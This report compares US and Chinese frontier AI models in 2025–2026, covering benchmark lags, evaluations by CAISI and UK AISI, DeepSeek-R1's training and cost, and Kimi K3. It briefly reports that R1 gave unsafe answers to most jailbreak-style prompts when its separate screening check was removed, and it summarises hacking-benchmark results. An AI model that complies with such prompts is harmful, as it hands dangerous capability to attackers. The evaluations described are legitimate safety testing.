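Inflated scores are common in both countries. SPAR compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results on the same tests and found that the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average. The size of this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, from August 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that training aimed at benchmarks is "the industry standard" at a remarkable number of companies, and that many of them buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. He adds that Zhipu has an extra incentive because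 its results on the Artificial Analysis index and similar rankings directly affect its share price.

Held-out tests don't always widen the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark of long office assignments, and K3 came second on it in July, behind Fable 5. Moonshot could not have trained on the benchmark's questions, though it could have trained on similar work. K3's strength in agent work therefore looks real, and lowering every Chinese model's public scores by a standard amount would be a mistake.

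### Web pages, mathematics and hacking

A single model can be ahead in one field and more than half a year behind in another. Axios reported that in July K3 took first place in Arena's test of web-page design, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and finished above Opus 4.8 on Arena's general text ranking. But scaling01 noted that on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Someone could therefore reasonably conclude that China had caught up if they judged by web design, but not if they judged by math.

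Hacking gets separate attention because governments worry about it most. The scores that UK AISI and CAISI published for K3 in July show a wide gap.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, tasks on which the model reached the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Simulated network attack, average steps completed out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

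The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 finished the network simulation in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The simulation had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do against a well-protected company.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions refuse many of these tasks, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The scores therefore reflect what developers have built. The gap in what ordinary users can get from the models may be much smaller, and K3, the open model, may even do more on some tasks.

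UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. That estimate covers open models as a group, so K3's place in the range is uncertain. The range is longer than K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index and overlaps with its lag on the ECI. Distillation may explain some of the difference, since American models that refuse hacking requests provide few examples to copy.

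Overall figures also depend on how much weight each domain gets in the average. Hacking made up a fifth of the total weight in CAISI's evaluation of V4 and none of it in Moonshot's 35 benchmarks. Either choice can be reasonable, since a security agency has good reason to care about hacking and most businesses have no use for it.

### What public tests miss

All these estimates rest on models that outsiders can test, which leaves out the stronger ones that American companies use internally. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored a point higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index in April, about two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But it argues that the true gap is about six months, because Anthropic already had Claude Mythos internally in February.

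Raising the estimate from two months to six confuses the lag with the forward-looking gap. K2.6 did not match Mythos, so Mythos has no effect on its lag. The lag grows only if Anthropic had a model as good as K2.6 well before it released Opus 4.6. To justify the six-month figure, Anthropic would need to have had that model about four months before the release, or earlier still if Moonshot also held K2.6 back. Neither company publishes when it finishes its models, so outsiders can't properly correct for these delays.

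Unreleased models have a clearer effect on forecasts. scaling01's forecast of an eleven-month gap counts from the announcement of Mythos. The gap would be more than twelve months if counted from February 2026, when Anthropic's staff already had a version of the model, and about nine if counted from 9 June, when the similarly capable Fable 5 came out.

American release policy can also shrink the measured lag without any progress in China. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in July because the rules on releasing them were unsettled. If so, K3 looked closer to the frontier partly because stronger American models had not been released.

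Scores also don't account for a model's size or running cost. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4 and one trillion for K2.6. The American companies don't disclose sizes, but scaling01 estimates that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion, based on a remark by the head of the programming company Cursor. If that is right, Moonshot needed almost twice as many parameters for K3 to match it, which suggests that its techniques lag further behind than the scores indicate.

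Prices suggest the opposite. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on its index, against $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, citing the same company, gives $2.75 for Fable 5. But prices also reflect the seller's profit margin or willingness to lose money, so they are weak evidence about efficiency.

Token budgets affect these estimates because a model can often raise its score by working longer. thezvi noted that testers ran K3 at its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or Sol. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 120,000 output tokens and 83 turns per task for K3, up from 42,000 tokens and 54 turns for K2.6. K3 took about two and a half times as long per task as Fable 5. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of such a model, and an index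 that records only whether the task was done doesn't measure that limit.

CAISI caps the number of tokens, which puts models on a more equal footing but counts a model as failing even if it would have succeeded with more tokens. A generous budget, such as the 100 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI and CAISI allowed in their network simulation, is better for judging whether an attacker with plenty of time could do something at all. The cap is more informative for estimating how much work a country's AI could do on limited hardware.

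### Objections to CAISI's eight months

CAISI's estimate of the US lead was the longest of the prominent ones in 2026, and the agency is part of a government that regards China as a rival. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency "likely has its own political agenda". It also contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap widening, with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI's private tests have also drawn criticism because outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to see whether its tasks are fair or whether CAISI's agent program suits some models better than others.

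In its defence, CAISI used a list of benchmarks fixed in advance, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result, and published its formula, weights and token budgets. It has also promised to describe its method and PortBench more fully.

The published method is the most useful answer, because it lets outsiders do things like the rough averaging above. Fixing the list of tests in advance prevents a tester from picking them by their results, but the tester can still favour one side when drawing up the list. Readers also have to take CAISI's word that the list was fixed in advance, since its report doesn't point to an earlier public version.

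The GPQA check shows that CAISI had installed V4 properly, but answering science questions doesn't involve the agent program or the token cap, which could have affected V4's results on PortBench and the hacking test. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results would have been a stronger test.

CAISI's report also includes results that a propagandist would probably have left out, such as V4's wins in mathematics and its low running cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit outside the government, could rerun the ARC-AGI-2 test, on which V4 trailed badly.

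Other analysts' work limits how far politics could have distorted CAISI's eight-month figure. Epoch AI doesn't belong to any government, and its scores put K2.6, released the same month as V4, at least five months behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the gap between open and closed models on the ECI was slightly larger than in October 2025. This agrees better with CAISI than with the Artificial Analysis index, although four months is too short to establish a trend. Eight months is at the high end of estimates for spring 2026, but the weight CAISI gives to hacking and abstract puzzles can account for that without any bad faith.

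### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would ordinary users notice a difference? | Arena votes, read as win rates | Easy requests hide differences in ability |
| Which model should a company use for office work and programming? | The Artificial Analysis index, together with cost and time per task | Scores from before and after a revision don't compare |
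| How long ago did American models have the same general ability? | The lag on the ECI or on CAISI's scale | The choice of tests can move it by months |
| When will anyone be able to download a model with today's hacking ability? | The lag of open models on cyber tests, with safeguards switched off | Few tasks, so wide margins of error |
| How long could American companies pause before Chinese ones overtook them? | The forward-looking gap, including unreleased models | The companies keep the necessary dates and scores private |

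LiveBench doesn't fit any of these rows well. DeepSeek's model gives nearly as many good answers to LiveBench's questions as Anthropic's does. That result is useful to a buyer with similar questions, but it supports few conclusions about which country leads in technology.

The last row matters most for policy but has the least evidence, since the closest thing to an estimate is scaling01's forecast. American companies could improve the estimate by telling a body such as CAISI when each model finished training and how it scored at the time. CAISI could then publish a lag measured from the end of training, without revealing anything about individual models.

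## What was believed before DeepSeek-R1, and what did it change?

Epoch AI and CAISI had not yet built their capability scales in 2023 and 2024, so estimates of the Chinese lag in those years relied on visits, chip supplies and general impressions of the models. The best-known estimates came from Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later chairman of the US National Security Commission on AI. Some time before the 2024 elections, he told TIME that he thought China was two to three years behind, having just made his first trip there in three years. In Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview from the last year or so of the Biden administration, he put the gap at about two years.

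Schmidt gave Noema several reasons. At least four large Chinese technology companies were trying to train large models, but they had less money than their American rivals, and US export rules kept the best chips from them. Almost all the work he saw in China had started from open models published in the West. He compared the chip rules to a tax, because developers can train a large model on slower chips if they use more of them. The rules make catching up slower and more expensive, but still possible.

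These are good reasons to expect a gap, but they don't show how long it was. Taken literally, Schmidt's figures put Chinese developers at a level American ones had reached by ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Epoch AI's later calculations do not support that. Its series starts in 2023, and the longest lag in it is fourteen months. Schmidt also had policy in mind when he warned TIME that China would catch up "if we stop running", and Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reported his estimate alongside his view that premature regulation could make the US less competitive.

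Others argued about the lead without measuring it. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, called for strong chip controls two weeks before R1 came out. They relied on a forecast that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. That argument works about equally well whether the lead is six months or two years.

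### Estimates in months

Schmidt said, probably in late 2024, that he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind. He was speaking in a Bloomberg interview about a new book, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He said Chinese companies had released models in the previous couple of weeks that rivalled the best American ones, and that they had caught up or come very close. He named Alibaba's Qwen and a model the transcript spells "Hongyong", presumably Tencent's Hunyuan. His examples don't include DeepSeek, which suggests he was speaking before R1 made the company famous.

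Chinese developers can't have closed a two-year gap in a few weeks, so Schmidt's earlier estimate was probably too long. His later one may have been too short, because developers choose which results to publish with a new model.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, remembered a much shorter gap. In March 2025 he told Reuters that China had previously been six to nine months behind, and behind in everything (The Kathmandu Post, 2025). That agrees well with Epoch's average of seven months, but Lee gave the figure after R1, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 2024. Liang and Li (2025), reporting for DIGITIMES Asia, recall that nine months earlier he had said China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment". The two statements are compatible, since a country can be a few months behind in models and still lack a widely used product.

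### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it published the weights of V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design that activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computing needed to train and run it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading American models that did not reason at length before answering.

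R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is the V3 base model trained to reason at length, as OpenAI's o1 models did, starting with o1-preview in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model wrote sixteen answers to each maths or programming question, and software checked whether each was right. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the sixteen. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

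An early version trained only in this way, R1-Zero, went from solving 16 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, to 78 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added further training stages to produce R1.

| Benchmark | Content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | DeepSeek V3 | OpenAI o1 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
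| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 16% | 39% | 79% | 80% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 78% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 51% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 45% | 50% | 62% | 53% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 65% | 59% | 76% | 72% |
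| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 28% | 25% | 47% | 30% |

In DeepSeek's own comparisons, R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where the training method works best because software can easily check answers. It was behind o1 in code editing, science questions and especially factual recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no long reasoning stage, did slightly better than both on software repair. Guo and colleagues say they had done little of the new training on software engineering because the tests take so long to run.

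In mathematics, R1 matched the version of o1 in the table, which dates from 17 December 2024 and was 34 days old when R1 was released. Most headlines were about this gap, though it was about four months if counted from o1-preview. In factual recall, R1 was more than eight months behind, since it scored below the 38 per cent achieved by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o that DeepSeek tested.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

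The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 export rules. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

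The figure is therefore the hypothetical rent for one successful training run of V3. It excludes the additional training that turned V3 into R1, although commentators often quoted it as R1's cost. DeepSeek said the figure also excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which change one part of a design to see how much it matters. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that DeepSeek had not rented its servers and had done more than one run.

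Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated DeepSeek's total spending in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025. He cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Nobody had confirmed the number. If it was right, and if all the chips were as fast as an H800, the whole fleet could have completed the V3 training run in 56 hours. Most of DeepSeek's computing power would then have gone into experiments, other models and serving customers, as it does at American companies.

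The reported hours look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (November 2025) used formulas fitted to earlier models to estimate that V3's training took 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10 per cent less than DeepSeek had reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was also lower than DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper computing. The paper concluded that DeepSeek's training still followed the known relationship between a model's size, its training data and the computing it needs.

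This calculation supports the claim only up to a point. It uses the model's size, which anyone can check from the published weights, and the usual rule for how much text a model of that size needs. The rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported, but outsiders can't check how many DeepSeek used. The calculation shows that an ordinary training run for such a model would cost about this much, but it can't prove that the run went as described.

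### The market on 27 January

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, cutting the company's value by about $600 billion, a record one-day loss. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could match the best American models for a few million dollars, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month by then. Amodei thought that V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it when it came out. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its chain of reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer.

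The fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence of how far Chinese models lagged, because investors were reacting to the cost of training. By their reasoning, a Chinese model that was a year behind but a hundred times cheaper to train would also have been bad news for a chip maker. Amodei called the fall baffling. He argued that companies respond to cheaper training by spending the same money on a better model, so efficiency gains don't reduce the demand for chips.

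### Seven to ten months

Amodei also gave the most careful estimate of the lag from those weeks. He wrote that V3 was close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. He was comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his own company, Anthropic, had trained nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay. DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before the essay, in November and December 2024, which leaves a gap of seven to ten months.

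The estimate therefore counts from when each model was trained, which outsiders can rarely do. The gap between release dates is shorter, about six months, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and V3 in December. V3 was only "close to" Sonnet's level. It trailed the October version of Sonnet on software repair but was well ahead in mathematics.

Amodei used a second calculation to argue that V3's low cost was not unusual. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of four each year. Nine to twelve months of progress should then make a model of Sonnet's quality three to four times cheaper. He also considered V3 weaker than Sonnet, by enough to account for another factor of two, so it should have cost six to eight times less. He said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $40 million,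 V3 was about four to seven times cheaper, which is on or slightly short of the trend.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Amodei said his factor of four was a guess. A 2020 paper from his team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, a year of progress and the same factor of two for quality would make V3 only 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet, so DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. He had reasons for a higher rate, since the old estimate left out better hardware and more efficient engineering, and he thought progress had sped up since then. But outsiders can't verify either Sonnet's cost or the factor of two.

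He also had an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he argued in the essay that V3 gave no reason to loosen chip controls, which is easier to argue if V3 was an expected step on a known curve. This is a reason to check his estimate against other people's measurements, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### The case for parity

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, rejected Amodei's reading. It objected that the Sonnet he called better at coding was a newer version than the one he used to date the lag. If so, his estimate of a seven-to-ten-month lag combined the age of the older version with the abilities of the newer one. The objection has some merit because Amodei didn't say which version he meant. The post also argued that Chinese open models had already caught up with American closed ones and might soon overtake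 them.

Other evidence also suggested that China was catching up. According to Guo and colleagues, on 24 January 2025 R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in an Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. Lee told Reuters in March that China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in others, which according to Tech Wire Asia (2025) included infrastructure software engineering. Lee also had a stake, since his company, 01.AI, is a Chinese AI developer and benefits when people believe that Chinese AI is catching up.

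Amodei agreed that R1 had roughly reproduced o1 but thought such a match would not last. Companies had only just started to scale up the training that produces long reasoning. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to change quickly as companies began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this training.

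Later measurements support Amodei's estimate of the lag more than they support parity. Epoch's average of seven months and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 are both close to his range, though neither is a direct test of V3. His expectation that the match would be temporary was less accurate at first. The lag on the ECI was only about four months half a year after R1, then grew to more than nine by the end of 2025.

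The claim of parity holds up better for particular skills than for AI in general. By January 2025, a Chinese model had matched the best available American model in contest mathematics, and mathematics was still a strength of DeepSeek V4 more than a year later. It was a mistake to infer from this that Chinese models had caught up overall.

Some people also doubted that DeepSeek had reached R1's level on its own. OpenAI said it had evidence that the company had distilled its models, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had not examined the evidence. Guo and colleagues write that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that they did not deliberately add such text. Distillation would not affect the lag, which measures what a model can do regardless of how it learned to do it. It would matter for forecasts, because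 a developer that depends on copying a stronger model would struggle to overtake it.

### Cost, openness and the number of capable laboratories

The most lasting surprise about the cost of V3 and R1 was probably that a Chinese company had cut it. According to Amodei, American companies had been making similar savings all along, but a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate them. This doesn't make Chinese AI as a whole cheaper to develop, especially if DeepSeek really owned about $1 billion worth of chips.

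Schmidt told Noema that open models flowed from the West to China, and he worried more about their spread than about the chip rules. R1's open weights reversed the flow by letting developers anywhere build on a Chinese reasoning model. DeepSeek also described its training method and released smaller models distilled from R1. Lee thought DeepSeek took a key step in closing the gap by working out how to train a reasoning model and publishing the method.

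Amodei considered the open weights "mostly a red herring". He told ChinaTalk that a strong model customers can only use over the internet matters about as much as one they can download. That is plausible for competition between companies, but less so for safety. DeepSeek's service screens conversations with a separate check, which anyone running the downloaded model can leave out. When Guo and colleagues tested R1 on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, it gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of them without the check and 4 per cent with it.

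R1 also changed how many Chinese companies outsiders took seriously. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for more than a year, so R1 was less of a surprise to him than to the public. But by the end of 2025 three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were almost level on the ECI, so a setback at any one of them would have done little to lengthen the Chinese lag.

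## How have the estimates moved since DeepSeek-R1?

Between February 2025 and December 2026, estimates of the Chinese lag ranged from a few weeks to a year. Those from May 2026 alone ranged from four to twelve months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and Epoch AI found open-weight models four months behind closed ones. Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

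Changes over time are easier to judge when one estimator repeats the same comparison, as a few have done. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies much the same method to a newer Chinese model two months after CAISI's report on V4. Bloomberg Intelligence has published the percentage gap on LiveBench several times, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives its earlier readings. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, compares open-weight models with closed ones on an index he keeps fixed, as HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes.

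| Date | Who estimated | What they compared | Lag or score gap | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Core technologies, by his own impression | 3 months in some, ahead in others | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Jul 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | Qwen3 and US models on the ECI | 4 months | Qwen3 update |
| Sep 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek and US models on 19 benchmarks | US ahead by over 20% in software and hacking | White House request |
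| Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and US models | Behind on agent tasks, no figure in months | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Dec 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | DeepSeek-V3.2 and US models on the ECI | Over 9 months | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek V4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and US models on nine benchmarks | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 |
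| May 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The most dangerous hacking abilities | 6 to 12 months | – |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI | 4 months, 8 points | – |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Level with a model 6 months older | GLM-5.2 |
| Jul 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models in hacking | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 |
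| Jul 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | Frontier models in general | "A matter of weeks" | Kimi K3 |
| Jul 2026 | Nathan Lambert, Interconnects | Frontier models in general | 3 to 5 months | Kimi K3 |
| Jul 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 and closed models | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Kimi K3 |
| Jul 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores for June | 6% | GLM-5.2 |
| Sep 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task that open and closed models can do | 4.4 months | – |
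| Oct 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | 3% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| By Nov 2026 | Barry, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models in hacking | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 |
| Nov 2026 | Tom's Hardware | A projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 months | Chip rules and distillation defences |
| Dec 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and US frontier models | 6.5 months | – |
| Dec 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese and US frontier models | 6 to 7 months | – |
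| Dec 2026 | Sebastian Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models on a fixed index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

### Official tests in 2025

A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. This is one person's account, and the official wants the government to test Chinese models faster. If the account is right, the government had measurements of R1 while investors and politicians were still relying on DeepSeek's own figures to argue about it.

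CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, the May update of R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average. But in May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests.

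Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". CAISI did not give the lag in months, and his description fits some of the tests much better than others. The scores below come from CAISI's next evaluation, published on 12 December 2025, which tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | Content | DeepSeek R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
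|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 26.7% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking | 16.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 25.4% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 72.6% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 75.0% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 82.2% | 91.8% |
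| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 58.3% | 77.6% | 84.3% | 66.7% | 91.9% |

DeepSeek's V3.1 beat Opus 4, a model three months older, on both maths contests but scored 30 percentage points lower on CVE-Bench, a hacking test. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one maths contest but lost to Opus 4 on all three tests of hacking and software. These scores put Moonshot at most three months behind in one kind of mathematics and more than five months behind in agent work.

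R1's software score also shows how much an agent test depends on its set-up. DeepSeek reported that R1 fixed 49 per cent of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified, but CAISI measured 25 per cent. Their results on GPQA, which needs no agent program, differ by only about one percentage point. CAISI's budgets also lower American models' scores on SWE-Bench, so the comparison between countries is more reliable than the scores themselves.

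CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It saw the model as a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI, because several Chinese companies were now working at the domestic frontier. A month after release, developers had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1 over the same period.

On the ECI, the lag grew from four months in July to more than nine by the end of December, because no Chinese flagship improved on Qwen3's July score. The December lag was the longest since R1's release almost a year earlier.

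### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the model trailed the leading ones by three to six months. Its own benchmark table showed V4 level with models about two months old, which implied a shorter lag. Developers seldom volunteer that they are behind, so the statement makes the two-month figure hard to defend as a measure of general ability. DeepSeek's estimate is shorter than CAISI's eight months and close to what the ECI gave for Moonshot's K2.6 that month.

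Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Those comparisons put the lag at about six months overall and a little over four months in hacking. Zhipu had claimed that the model's programming ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

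CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but its set of tests also changed. The V4 evaluation gave a fifth of the weight to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 did badly. The GLM-5.2 results include no abstract puzzles and add ExploitBench, a second hacking test. Across the eight benchmarks both models took, GLM-5.2 led V4 by seven points on hacking challenges and scored within about two points of it on the rest. Some of the two-month improvement probably comes from dropping the puzzles, and most of the rest from hacking results.

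CAISI ran the maths benchmarks with a prompt that Zhipu recommends, which raised the scores by 5 to 10 per cent, so it does not seem to have biased the tests against Zhipu.

UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, and it gives a range because the gap depended on the type of task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short, narrow tasks, which puts it four months behind. Long simulated attacks also require a model to string individual steps together. On those, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which puts it seven months behind.

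Chinese executives drew bolder conclusions from GLM-5.2. In June, Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a rival to Claude Fable 5 before the end of the year (Shen, 2026). Tang had shares to sell, and outside analysts forecast a longer forward-looking gap. They expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable only in early 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a day or so before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. Developers could use it online immediately, but Moonshot held back the weights until 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten every leading American model in Arena's test of web-page design and tied GPT-5.6 Sol in its general text ranking. It also warned that people had been using K3 for only hours and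 that early demonstrations might overstate its reliability. K3 cost roughly $12 per million tokens, far more than earlier Chinese models.

The next day Axios was less cautious, writing that America's commanding lead was "gone". It said American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, including CAISI's estimate of eight months, but that this lead might have collapsed. It cited K3's Arena results, its price and developers' reactions. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release stronger models, which could restore some of the lead. David Sacks was just as quick to cite K3 in his case for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

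Ryan Fedasiuk wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Shen reported his claim that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks" in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Fedasiuk contrasted this with the conventional wisdom that Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell by about three weeks between V4 and K3. V4 was 2.2 months behind in April, and scaling01 put K3 about a month and a half behind, so "a matter of weeks" is a fair reading of the index. The lag on this index was never six to eight months, which is the kind of figure that Epoch AI and CAISI produce on other scales. Comparing an older figure from one of those scales with the new index figure would wrongly suggest that most of the gap had suddenly closed.

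Nathan Lambert revised his view more modestly, writing in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from a "debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five. As evidence, he cited K3 ranking second on the index of the testing company Vals AI, third on Artificial Analysis's index and first in web design. In his view, R1 had come close to the frontier because DeepSeek was quick to adopt a new technique, whereas Moonshot had done well at everything American companies work on, from data to architecture. He thought K3 should make people consider it more likely that China could take the lead outright.

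Lambert did not calculate his range, but it fits K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. He advocates for open models and used to build them at the research institute Ai2, so a strong Chinese open model suits his argument. He also thought the exact figure mattered less than people supposed, writing that society has very little time to prepare for what open models can do, whether they are three, six or nine months behind.

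The sceptics accepted that K3 was good but objected to the phrase "caught up". thezvi thought Moonshot was closer in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks, than in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. K3 would therefore excel at some jobs and disappoint at others. scaling01 added that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, so comparing release dates could understate their lead by another month. scaling01 also suspected that Chinese companies had caught up with one generation of American models just as a much larger generation was about to appear, and wrote that nobody would be talking about catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.

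The official test results came out on 23 July, a week after the announcement. UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the best American models in hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, but did not estimate the lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the assessment showed a lag closer to six months.

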